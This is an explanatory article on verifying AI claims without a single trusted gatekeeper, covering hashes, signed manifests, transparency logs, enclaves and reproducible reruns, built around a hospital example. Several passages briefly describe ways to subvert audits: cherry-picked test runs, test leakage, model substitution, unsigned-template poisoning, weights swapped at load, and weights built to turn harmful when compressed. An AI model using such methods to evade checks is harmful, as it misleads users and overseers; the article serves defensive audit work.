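# Auditing AI systems without relying on a single gatekeeper

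## What it takes to check an AI system without one trusted party

Auditing an AI system means checking, from outside the company that built it, whether claims about it are true. The claims may concern the system itself, such as which model it runs or how it scored on a test, or the company, such as whether its staff follow its published safety rules. The public has only one party's word for most of these claims. Usually that party is the developer, the organisation that trains the model and controls its weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). Sometimes it is a single evaluator, leaderboard or regulator. When nobody else can check the claim, that party is a gatekeeper, and outsiders must either trust it or do without the information. Researchers in computer security, cryptography and AI policy have been developing checks that depend less on trusting any one party.

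Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer questions from nurses and patients. It buys access from a developer who claims in a brochure that the model answered 460 of 500 safety questions (92%) acceptably. The hospital has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs to the model and read the outputs. It has never seen the model's weights or the 500 questions, and its only evidence that anyone ran the test is the developer's claim.

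### Five claims in one number

The brochure seems to make a single claim. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the report from which this line of work descends, define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood evidence and arguments can raise or lower. They also borrow a method from aviation and nuclear engineering, known as Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which an engineer breaks a large claim into smaller ones and spells out how each piece of evidence supports each of them. Do that to the brochure and five claims come out:

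1. The developer tested the same model that it now serves to the hospital.
2. It ran the test honestly.
3. The questions had not leaked into the model's training.
4. The test measures what matters to the hospital.
5. The company follows its stated safety practices.

Any of these can be false while the other four are true, and evidence for one does very little for the rest.

The first step is to establish which model is being checked, because a developer rarely has just one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that hold portfolios of models, including snapshots from different points in training, previews for partners and versions adjusted for particular customers. Even when a snapshot stays the same, users can get different behavior once someone edits its standing instructions, loosens a filter or routes some of them to another model. Model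 substitution, which means serving users a different or altered model under the promised name, can therefore happen without anyone meaning to deceive. The hospital needs a way to identify the tested model and a way to confirm that today's answers come from it.

Running a test honestly takes more than reporting the total accurately. Suppose each answer has a 90% chance of being acceptable every time the model runs. One run of 500 questions will then score 90%, give or take a point or so. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the best score, the number in the brochure will average about 92%, even though it comes from a genuine run. To catch this, the hospital needs a record of all the runs, a rule the developer announced beforehand about which run counts, or a fresh run by somebody else.

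Rerunning the same questions would not reveal leakage, though. If 250 of the 500 questions were in the training data and the model had memorised acceptable answers to all of them, a total of 460 would mean it answered only 210 of the other 250 acceptably, or 84%. Every rerun would still give 92%. Evidence of leakage has to come from the training data or from new questions written after training ended.

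Someone who knows the ward has to read the questions to judge whether the test measures what matters, and a pharmacist is better placed to do this than a computer scientist. If 60 of the 500 questions concern drug doses and all 40 failures are among them, the model gets only a third of the dose questions right, and the hospital had been planning to use it for doses.

The company may also make promises about its practices, such as retesting after every update and telling customers about incidents. Sending prompts to the model won't show the hospital whether the company keeps these promises. Someone has to ask the company for its internal logs and records of decisions, and talk to its staff.

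### How a lone gatekeeper fails

The hospital's easiest course is to accept the verdict of one respected body, such as a national testing institute. That may work well for years, but it can also go wrong in several ways.

The institute may make a mistake. It might test the system with the filters on when the hospital runs it with them off, or publish a finding in March that an update makes misleading by April. Every checker makes mistakes like these, but when a gatekeeper makes them, nobody else has the materials needed to notice.

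A single trusted auditor may drift towards the interests of those it judges. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, where accounting frauds continued despite audits, as examples of the risk when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Critics of credit-rating agencies make a similar argument about the years before 2008. Too much deference to a company can also cause harm. They blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters on excessive self-certification, which let commercial pressure override safety concerns. AI evaluators are in a weaker position than accountants because they depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An institute that publishes a harsh report on one model may worry about losing access to the next.

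Even if the institute is honest, anyone who steals the key it uses to sign its verdicts can issue verdicts in its name. Intruders did something similar in 2011, when they used the systems of the Dutch firm DigiNotar to issue false website certificates.

A gatekeeper can also refuse access, which leaves a hospital that doubts the 92% figure with no one else to appeal to. When the developer is the gatekeeper, it has a large say in who examines the system, when they examine it and what they may publish. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who let outsiders see non-public material typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public.

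### The case for having one anyway

A gatekeeper still has several advantages, and the first is expertise. Few hospitals employ anyone who could find a flaw in a developer's internal safety argument, and it would be absurd for every hospital in the country to hire such a person to examine the same model when one competent body could do it once for all of them.

Confidentiality is the stronger argument, because some of what an auditor needs to see should stay secret: the weights, customers' data, and the details of how a company thinks someone might misuse its model to build a weapon. Safety test questions also lose their value once they are public. Brundage and colleagues conclude that openness alone cannot settle claims about the most capable systems, and that experts with privileged access have to examine the private material and report on it. There is some evidence that this works. The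 British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

A single body with a standing arrangement can also start testing as soon as a new model is ready, whereas five bodies would first have to agree on terms. A single body also makes it easier to assign blame. If a patient comes to harm, the family, the insurer and the court will all want to hold one party responsible for approving the system. Five partial checkers could each truthfully say that the part that failed was not their responsibility.

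Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private auditors under public oversight. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace with the technology, and they argue that spreading the work keeps power over AI oversight from concentrating in one institution. This addresses the worry about power better than it addresses the hospital's problem, because a hospital reading one auditor's report on a developer still relies on that auditor alone, however many others are in the market.

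The balance probably differs between the five claims. Checking whether two files contain the same model is mechanical, so giving the task to a trusted expert wastes the expert's time. But only a person with access and judgement can find out whether managers overrule their own safety staff, so it is hard to check that claim without something close to a gatekeeper.

### The basic tools

Six tools do most of the mechanical work.

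A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a string of fixed length, and a change to any part of the file changes the string beyond recognition. Under SHA-256, a common choice, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" with a capital gives one that begins 185f8db3. Model weights are just very large files, so the same trick works on them. If the institute writes down the hash of the weights it tested, anybody who holds a set of weights later can hash them and see whether they match. (The hospital, unfortunately, does not hold them.)

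A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer signs with a private key, which she keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the linked public key. If the institute signs the line "460 of 500" and someone alters it to "480 of 500", the check fails. But the signature does not make the line true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of where cryptography and AI meet, gives the example of cameras that sign the photographs they take. A user can photograph an AI-generated picture on a high-resolution monitor and get a validly signed photograph.

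A commitment is a published value that binds its author to hidden data without revealing the data, which she releases later. The institute might write its 500 questions in January, publish a hash of the file, run the test in March and release the questions in June. Anyone can then hash the released file and confirm that nobody swapped questions after seeing the answers. A hash alone does not hide a secret that has few possible values. If the institute committed to a score by hashing only the number, anyone could hash all 501 possible scores and find the match. To prevent this, the author adds a long random number to the secret before hashing and releases both later.

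A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner. Ordinarily, whoever controls a computer's operating system can read what any program on it is doing, but an enclave blocks this. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how the chip encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. iPhones keep the face data for unlocking the screen in an enclave. In the hospital's case, the developer could load its weights, and the institute could load its questions, into an enclave on a rented machine. The right program would then run the test without showing either side the other's material.

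How would anybody at a distance know that the enclave is running the right program? That is the job of attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The hospital's computer checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the program the institute examined, and only then sends a patient's question. (The word also has a looser use. RAND applies it to technical assurances about a model's properties generally, fairness included.)

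A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the usual classroom example, someone wants to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to him, are different. The friend holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Anyone who sees the colours can answer correctly every time, but a guesser is right only half the time and has about one chance in a million of being right in all twenty rounds. The friend is eventually convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

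To make a model's answers checkable, the developer first publishes a commitment *c* to its weights *w*. When the hospital sends a question *x* and receives an answer *y*, the developer attaches a proof that there are weights *w* that match *c* and with which the model produces *y* when given *x*. Checking the proof takes far less work than running the model, and the hospital learns nothing about *w* beyond what the answer reveals. In current practice the proof is a short file and doesn't require the back and forth used in the two-ball example.

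### Integrity and confidentiality

Everyday talk of a "secure" test conflates two goals. Integrity means that nobody falsified the result. Confidentiality means that the secrets used to obtain it did not leak. The hospital wants integrity for the score, while the developer wants confidentiality for its weights, the institute for its questions, and patients for whatever they type.

Publishing the weights, questions and answers lets anyone with enough computing power repeat a test, but it leaves nothing secret. If the developer runs the test privately instead, the secrets stay safe, but outsiders have to take its word for the score. The traditional way to get some verification and some secrecy is a gatekeeper, a trusted person who sees the secrets and vouches for the result. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs aim to provide the same combination with less reliance on anyone's word.

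Confidentiality also depends on integrity. Allen and colleagues point out that an encrypted connection to a model does not protect a patient's privacy if the program at the other end forwards every question to an insurance company.

### Does "trustless" mean anything?

Cryptocurrency developers often call tools of this kind "trustless", meaning that users need not rely on any particular person or institution. That description is worth checking for each tool.

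| Tool | What it establishes | What the hospital must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | The hash function, and whoever supplied the hash to compare against |
| Digital signature | The holder of a key approved this message | That nobody stole the key, and that the signer told the truth |
| Commitment | The data have not changed since publication | That the data were any good to begin with |
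| Secure enclave with attestation | Which software ran, out of its owner's reach | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine, and the software itself |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A computation came out as stated | A mathematical assumption, the proof software, and the choice of computation |

The last column is never empty, but some entries are much more worrying than others. If hospital staff hash a file themselves, then for practical purposes they no longer need to trust the person who sent it. They still have to assume that nobody can construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, but cryptographers have been trying to do that for over twenty years without success.

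With an enclave, the hospital relies on the company that made the chip instead of the developer. Allen and colleagues note that nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer, working with a spy agency, from issuing valid attestations for a fake enclave. The hospital must also trust the data-centre operator, since the enclaves in today's server processors offer little defence against someone with physical access to the machine. This may well be a good trade for the hospital, because a chip maker has no obvious reason to care whether the score was 92% or 84% unless it has invested in the developer.

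The hospital can also divide its trust among several institutes. If it asks three and accepts only what at least two of them report, no single dishonest institute can fool it. This protection is weaker if the institutes share one set of questions or depend on fees from the same developer, because they are then more likely to be wrong in the same way.

Someone also has to choose the test. Even a flawless proof that 460 answers passed would not show who decided what "acceptable" means, or whether that person had ever worked on a ward. Allen and colleagues make the same point about permanent public records, which preserve a wrong entry as securely as a right one. Calling any of these tools "trustless" therefore overstates what they do. It is more useful for the hospital to ask whom it still has to trust and what they would gain by cheating.

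### From the 2020 report to the present

The programme goes back to a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, whose organisers published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* a year later. Technology companies had been issuing ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers board a plane because of the laws, institutions and technology behind it, rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

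The report set out ten mechanisms. Four were institutional: outside audits, exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker, bounties for finding bias and safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents between companies. Three concerned software: audit trails, research into how models work internally, and machine learning that protects private data. The last three concerned hardware: secure chips for AI, precise accounting of computing power, and computing power for academics so that they could test industry's claims. The report did not settle who would pay for the audits, but it sketched several ways to organize them, including an independent body with government-backed powers to punish, a system wholly inside government, private expert firms, and internal audits whose results the company then publishes.

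Brundage and colleagues also warned that some important claims cannot be verified, and that even a full set of checks would not make developers behave responsibly without governments and standards bodies to align their incentives. They suggested that attestation might one day assure customers, such as the hospital, that a cloud service was not secretly running a weaker model than it advertised. The hardware of 2020 was not ready for this, because enclaves existed on general-purpose chips while AI work was moving to specialised ones. In one demonstration on an ordinary processor, training a small image-recognition network inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data, against 12.3 outside, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%.

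That gap has narrowed more than any other. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, made an enclave mode generally available on its H100 processor in June 2024 and has since extended it to newer chips. Allen and colleagues report that it slows a language model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights) by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. Several smaller companies sell access to models running in enclaves.

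Zero-knowledge proofs are further from practical use. Allen and colleagues consider them several orders of magnitude too slow for the largest language models. They cite a benchmark in which one proof took about a minute to produce on a powerful rented server, for networks of some 18 million parameters.

Outside auditing has grown from almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues rate audits on four AI Assurance Levels, which rise as an audit relies less on the company's word. In their survey of the field as of December 2025, they count the non-profit evaluator METR's review of a risk report from the developer Anthropic among the first audits to reach even the lowest level. Participation was voluntary, and only a few developers took part. Most evaluators had the same black-box access as the hospital, and some companies' published safety documents did not name their evaluators. Companies also frequently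 updated their systems without giving outsiders the access to assess them again.

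## Recording which model was audited

An audit report is useful only if its readers can tell which version of a model the auditor examined. Suppose a national institute reruns the brochure's 500 safety questions and gets the same count of 460 acceptable answers. The hospital then needs a description of the tested system exact enough that nobody can later pass off a different system as the one tested.

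The procedure for producing that description goes like this:

1. The developer collects every file that affects the answers: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), the safety filters and the software that runs the model. It hashes each file and writes the names and hashes into one list, known as a manifest.
2. The institute hashes the files it is about to test and compares the results with the manifest.
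3. The developer signs the manifest.
4. The developer submits the signed manifest to a transparency log, a public record whose past entries nobody can change without detection. The log's operator returns an entry number and a proof that the entry is there.
5. The institute runs its test and names the log, the entry number and the manifest's hash in its report.

A developer can publish a hash of the weights without revealing anything about them. A short secret, such as a brief system prompt, is easier to guess, so the developer needs to add a random number before hashing it. An ordinary server can hash a hundred-gigabyte model in minutes.

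People will be tempted to skip step 2. An institute with black-box access has no files to hash, so it has to trust the developer's claim that the entry describes the system that produced the answers. To avoid this, the institute needs either the files or an attestation from a secure enclave.

Updates cause most of the work. A developer that adjusts its filter every day will make 365 entries a year, and the institute's report covers only one of them. Because the manifest lists each file separately, the hospital can at least see that the weights are the same as in March and only the filter has changed. Somebody still has to decide which changes are large enough to need a new test.

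### Files that people leave out

Many publishers sign only a model's weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that exploits this. People who share models openly tend to treat templates and configuration files as code that anyone may edit, so the signature doesn't cover them. A publisher could block the attack by signing the whole bundle, provided users check the signature whenever the model runs, but this is rare.

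Each of the following can change the answers while the hash of the weights stays the same.

| Component | What it does | A change that would matter to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Someone deletes the line that sends dose questions to a pharmacist |
| Safety filter | Blocks some questions and answers | Someone loosens it after complaints about refusals |
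| Chat template | Arranges the conversation into the text that the model reads | Someone adds a hidden instruction to every question |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input | A mismatched version splits drug names in ways the model never saw in training |
| Sampling settings | Control how randomly the model picks its words | More randomness makes a rare bad answer more common |
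| Serving software | Loads the weights and computes the answers | An update cuts off long patient histories |

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt and then began publishing its prompts. An auditor who had hashed only the weights would not have detected that change.

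Serving software can also replace a model's weights. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions an attack, built by security researchers, that swaps the weights as a server loads the model. A hash of the file on disk therefore may not identify the weights the server runs.

### Compressed copies

A more ordinary problem is that people rarely run the exact weights that a developer signed. They run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits (often about 4 instead of 16) so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The copy has a different hash from the original and is usually made by someone other than the developer. That person can sign the copy, but someone who had added a backdoor to it could also produce a valid signature.

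The obvious check is to repeat the compression from the signed original and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined how often the public record allows this. In August 2026, the researchers took the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF models, a common format for quantized models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two contained no usable file, and none of the other 198 recorded all the conditions under which the publisher had compressed the model, such as the compiler and the type of processor. The original weights and the calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, so in most cases the missing piece was this technical record.

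The compiler matters because some builds of the software multiply and add in a single step and round once, while others round after each operation. The tiny difference occasionally changes the scale chosen for a block of weights, and the program then stores different numbers. Liu and Tsai measured almost no effect on quality. The two versions scored 10.750 and 10.744 on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. But their hashes are completely different, so an honest file fails the comparison just as a tampered one would.

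These files can sometimes be checked. For four repositories from one publisher, the information on the model's description page was not enough to recreate any of the 4-bit files tested. After adding the rounding setting and the publisher's list of which parts of the model to store at which precision, Liu and Tsai produced identical copies of seven of the eight files they tried (four of them 8-bit) on a common type of processor. They could not recreate the calibration file, which the program uses to identify the weights that matter most. Recomputing it from the same text gave slightly different values, and using those values changed 141 of the 335 blocks of numbers in one model. A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file itself and include its hash in the manifest.

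Requiring an exact hash match is much safer than accepting a near match. In Liu and Tsai's main comparison, someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights and stay within the range of honest variation, and a carefully aimed edit escaped their statistical test altogether.

An easier solution in the hospital's case is for the institute to test and hash the compressed file that the developer will serve. If the developer compresses the model after the audit, the report describes a file that nurses and patients won't use.

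### What happened with website certificates

The web had a similar problem before AI developers did. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site sends a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and every browser has a list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. Any authority on the list could issue a certificate for any site without the owner's knowledge, so the whole system was about as secure as its worst-run authority.

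In 2011 that member was DigiNotar, the Dutch authority whose systems intruders used to issue false certificates. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, dates the start of the attack to mid-June. For almost two months someone used false certificates to eavesdrop on email and web browsing in Iran, and DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the government. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that the attack may have affected up to 300,000 Iranian users. The eavesdropping was discovered because Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and a user in Iran asked about the warning Chrome gave him.

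The clean-up was hard because nobody had a complete list of what DigiNotar had signed. The security firm Fox-IT found 531 false certificates. In its final report, quoted in Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, Fox-IT warned that the intruder might have issued others that were still unknown. Browser makers could not block only the false certificates, so they stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's, including those of honest customers (De Tomas Colatin, *DigiNotar (2011)*), and the company went bankrupt.

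Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, whose specification appeared in 2013. When authorities issue certificates, they add them to public logs, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested. In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that arrive without evidence of logging.

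An AI developer's signing key poses the same danger. If a thief uses it to sign a doctored model, every hospital that checks the signature will accept the file. If hospitals accept only logged models, the thief must also log the doctored one, which leaves a public record.

### How the log works

If a log is just a list on a website, its operator can quietly edit it. Certificate Transparency prevents this with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one.

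In a log with eight entries, for example, the operator hashes each entry. It then joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes, and repeats the process to get two and finally one, called the root. Changing a single character in any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes both.

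An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log, without anyone having to download the rest. Suppose the institute's report names entry 3:

1. The hospital hashes entry 3 itself.
2. The operator supplies the hash of entry 4. The hospital combines the two and gets the hash for entries 3 and 4.
3. The operator supplies the hash for entries 1 and 2, and the hospital computes the hash for entries 1 to 4.
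4. The operator supplies the hash for entries 5 to 8, and the hospital computes the root.

If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. The operator cannot make up three hashes that produce the same root for a missing entry, because that would require finding different data with the same hash.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each added level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Three levels cover 2³ = 8 entries, and twenty cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so in a log of about a million entries the hospital needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes. A log of a billion entries would need only 30 hashes.

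The hospital can also use a consistency proof to check that the operator has only added to the log since its last visit. Suppose the hospital saved the root when the log had six entries, and there are now eight. The operator sends three hashes, covering entries 1 to 4, entries 5 and 6, and entries 7 and 8. The hospital combines the first two hashes, which should give the old root. Then it combines all three in the right order, which should give the new root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged.

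Neither proof shows that an entry is accurate. False entries have to be caught by monitors, which are people or programs that check every new entry for anything suspicious. The developer would watch for models signed in its name that it never released. The hospital, or more likely a service acting for many hospitals, would watch for new versions of the model it uses.

A dishonest operator can still cheat by keeping two logs, showing the hospital one that contains the doctored model and the developer's monitor one that does not. Each log is internally consistent, so both parties' checks succeed. They would notice only if they compared roots.

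Independent witnesses make that comparison for everyone. A witness stores the last root it saw and requires a consistency proof from the operator before signing a new one. This takes little work because the witness does not need to read the entries. Suppose the hospital accepts a root only when four of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would each need four signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If three signatures were enough, one dishonest witness could get both roots accepted by signing each of them, provided that two honest witnesses saw one history and the other two saw the other. However, the stricter rule prevents the hospital from accepting a new root when two witnesses are offline.

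### Who signs models in 2026

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signed manifest that can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. Publishers can sign with an ordinary long-lived key or through Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software.

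With Sigstore, nobody has to guard a key for years. The developer's training system proves its identity, much as a person logs in to one website with an account from another, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into Sigstore's public log, and the developer distributes the model with proof that they were logged. Users can therefore check the signature long after the certificate has expired. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says the log exists so that the developer can monitor it and catch a rogue insider who releases a model in the developer's name.

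Some companies now sign their models, but adoption is limited. Nvidia, the chip maker, has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, as NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains. Users check the models against a certificate downloaded from Nvidia, and Nvidia's instructions don't involve a public log. This protects against corrupted downloads, but if someone stole the signing key, Nvidia would have no public list on which to spot forgeries. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, although IBM's *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental. Google tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data, but OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) calls this an experiment.

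More people sign models than check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch models, found that operators still have to set up the check by hand. But the software company Red Hat ships a tool that verifies a model's signature before a server runs it.

All of this helps people who download models, but the hospital in the example sends questions to somebody else's server and never receives the model file. Sharif points out, in a draft proposal for an internet standard, that a Sigstore signature covers a stored model, not the answers a service returns.

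### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has tried to close that gap for its own customers. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promised that a device would send data only to a server that attests which software it is running, and only if that software is in a public log. Willison (2024) compared the log with those for web certificates. Because the device refuses automatically, this is stronger than a log that somebody might consult later.

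Apple also publishes the software for inspection and has committed to doing so within 90 days. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers verify the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac. In June 2026, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google's servers with Nvidia chips. Apple promised an append-only record of the machines involved and said the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

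Apple's public commitments do not establish that the log covers the model's weights. In the 2024 announcement, as copied on the ComputerBase forum, Apple promises to log measurements "of all code", and in the 2026 announcement it promises to publish "all binaries". Weights are data that the code reads, and neither promise mentions them. Apple may log a hash of the weights anyway, but an outsider should not assume that it does.

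Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, put thousands of test questions to Apple's model between December 2025 and early March 2026. To check that the model stayed the same throughout, they repeated some of the questions and got the same results, even though Apple had announced a new model in January. This is decent evidence, but they had to get it from the model's answers rather than from the log.

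Dittmar and colleagues also found that the servers did not behave quite as the public source code suggests. The code checks the signature of a token that a device sends with each request, but when they overwrote the signature with zeros, the server accepted the token anyway. The practical danger was small, because an attacker would still have needed another valid token. But a list of source files is not enough to show how the servers behave, since settings can switch a check off. Apple's own security guide has a chapter on settings and other assets that control the servers' behavior, according to the contents list that ConductAtlas reproduces.

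Outsiders also cannot compile Apple's source code and confirm that it produces the published software. Apple has released only part of the source, and Dittmar and colleagues report that its builds are not reproducible, meaning that compiling the same source independently would not produce an identical file. This is largely a choice, since Liu and Tsai note that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, are reproducible.

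Apple also designs the chips in the original servers, approves the software and publishes the log, so users still depend heavily on Apple. It had a conventional auditor, Ernst & Young, examine its controls over how it sets up the servers, as Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) records. Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, and the security firm NCC Group (2025) included the service's transparency log in an outside review.

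### When the log is right and the model is bad

A log does not stop anyone from making a false entry. If a thief signs and logs a doctored model on Monday and the developer's monitor reads the entry on Friday, hospitals may have been running the model for four days. Hospitals could wait a week before installing anything new, but this would also delay urgent repairs.

Monitoring is also harder for models than for websites. Google could recognise the false certificate in 2015 because it had the name google.com on it. An entry for a model holds a list of hashes, so a monitor can see that the developer replaced the safety filter, but only someone with access to the files can check whether the new one is worse. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) grades enclave systems by whether the company itself, an outside reviewer or the wider community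 does this review. If only the developer reviews its entries, the public has to rely on the developer's own judgement of its changes.

The developer could also log the audited model correctly but serve the hospital a different one. Apple's devices guard against this kind of swap in software by requiring an attestation of what a server is running before they send it data. A customer without an attestation has to rely on statistical tests of the model's answers.

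Finally, a signature identifies who released a model but does not show whether the model is safe. Nvidia's catalogue displays its "signed" badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. The badge confirms that the copy came from Nvidia, but Nvidia did not choose the training data. A malicious developer can also sign its own model. Liu and Tsai give the example of original weights designed to become harmful when compressed. The hospital would then receive a harmful model even though the compression was done honestly, every hash matched and the manifest was accurate.

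## Publishing enough for outsiders to repeat the result

A logged manifest shows an outsider which model the institute tested. She may still doubt that the model scored 460 out of 500 and want to check by running the test again. How much of it she can repeat depends on what the developer has published. Developers use the word "open" for anything from a file of test answers to a complete record of training, and these allow very different checks. Each row in the table below assumes that the developer has also published everything in the rows above it.

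| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts: each question with the model's answer and its grade | Whether the grades are fair and add up to 460 | Whether the model gave those answers, and whether there were other runs |
| The code that runs and grades the test | Whether a new run through the developer's service gives a similar score | Whether the service uses the audited model |
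| Weights | Whether that exact model gets the score, and how it does on tests the developer has never seen | What the model learned from |
| Training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Whether the 500 questions were in the published data, and whether training went as described | Whether the developer serves this model to customers |

Transcripts are the easiest of these to publish, and they let outsiders check the grading by hand. A pharmacist can read 500 answers in a few days. If she finds 30 that the developer graded as acceptable even though they leave out a warning about kidney disease, the score drops from 460 to 430, or 86%. If another language model did the grading, she also needs its name, version and instructions.

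The test code matters because small choices in it can change a score. It determines how each question is worded for the model, how many attempts the model gets and what happens when an answer is cut off. With the questions and the code, the hospital can repeat the test for the price of 500 requests.

When a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can check the file against the logged hash and run it without the developer's involvement. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can also keep their test questions secret by downloading the weights and keeping the questions on their own machines. Most models that people call open stop at this level, with public weights and private training data.

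### How much a second score can prove

Suppose the institute writes 500 new questions of the same kind, and the model answers 450 of them acceptably, or 90%. This doesn't show that the developer exaggerated. A score on 500 questions depends partly on which 500 somebody happened to choose, and the usual measure of that luck is the standard error:

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

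The new score has its own standard error of about 1.3 points. Combined with the other score's 1.2 points, this gives the difference between the scores a standard error of 1.8 points (√(1.2² + 1.3²)). The 2-point gap is barely larger than one standard error of the difference. Two honestly run tests of the same model would differ by 2 points or more in over a quarter of cases.

If the model had memorised half of the original questions, as in the earlier example, the hospital could expect a score of 84%. The gap would be 8 points, or nearly four standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in ten thousand tries.

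Asking more questions helps only up to a point, because the developer's own test had only 500. Even if the institute asked a million new questions and found a true rate of 90%, the brochure's figure would still be within two standard errors of it. But the hospital would then have a much better estimate than the brochure's.

These calculations assume that the new questions are as hard as the old ones and that each is independent of the others. Twenty questions about the same drug provide less information than twenty unrelated ones. Rerunning the original 500 avoids both problems, because the outsider can compare the answers one by one. If ten answers have gotten worse and all ten concern insulin, that is worth investigating regardless of the standard error. Rerunning the original questions cannot detect leakage, though, so a careful checker runs both sets.

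### Why the same question can get two answers

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and most services pick each one partly at random. An outsider who reruns a test can make the model always pick the most likely token, or fix the random seed. *CoRun* (2026) notes that even then, a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100. It adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

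AI chips split long sums into parts that they compute at the same time, and the split depends on the size of the job. To save money, a server also groups requests that arrive together into a batch. It might process a nurse's question alone at three in the morning and with thirty others at noon, and some of the sums will differ in their last digits. Usually nobody would notice, but when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks. Everything after that token depends on it, so the two answers can end up very different.

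In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave an open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do each operation on the chip, so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch of requests processed together. After that change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

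This "batch-invariant" method is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling eleven requests at once. When one of them needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. *CoRun* found that such kernels could take up to 36.2 times as long to multiply matrices, the main work in a language model, but that is the worst case for one operation, not the slowdown of a whole server.

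Both papers propose methods that take less compute. *LLM-42* lets the server produce tokens at full speed, then rechecks them in a fixed order and redoes any that differ. *CoRun* keeps the ordinary kernels and pads the batches so that each request runs under the same conditions every time.

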